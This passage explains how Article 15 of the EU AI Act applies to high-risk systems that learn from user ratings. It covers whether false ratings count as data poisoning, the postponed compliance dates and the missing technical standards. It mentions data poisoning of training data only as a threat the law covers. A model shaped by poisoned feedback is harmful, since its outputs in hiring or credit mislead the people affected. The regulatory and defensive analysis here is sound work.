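The fifth paragraph requires high-risk systems to be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to change how the systems behave. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, among other attacks. It is unclear whether a registered user who gives false ratings is an unauthorised third party, since the developer invited that person to rate answers. But the paragraph also refers broadly to attacks that try to manipulate the training data, which seems to cover false ratings no matter who submits them.

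Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not forbid high-risk systems to learn from users. It requires protective measures that suit the circumstances and the risks, but it sets no specific level of protection. A developer could therefore use an expected-loss calculation to help explain its choices, but a favourable result would not prove compliance.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit. The National Law Review reports that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force six days before that deadline and moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028. An online edition of the Act gives the same two dates for Article 15.

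The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the amendment, attributes the easing of the timetable to delays in the technical standards and in the national arrangements for supervising companies and checking their systems. The standards matter because a system that follows the official standard for a requirement is legally presumed to meet that requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still working on the rest.

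Developers of high-risk systems therefore have another year or more, but no finished standard for protecting a system that learns from its users. They may already be collecting training data for those systems. Feedback a company gathers from recruiters in 2026 could still be in the training data for a hiring tool it launches in 2028.
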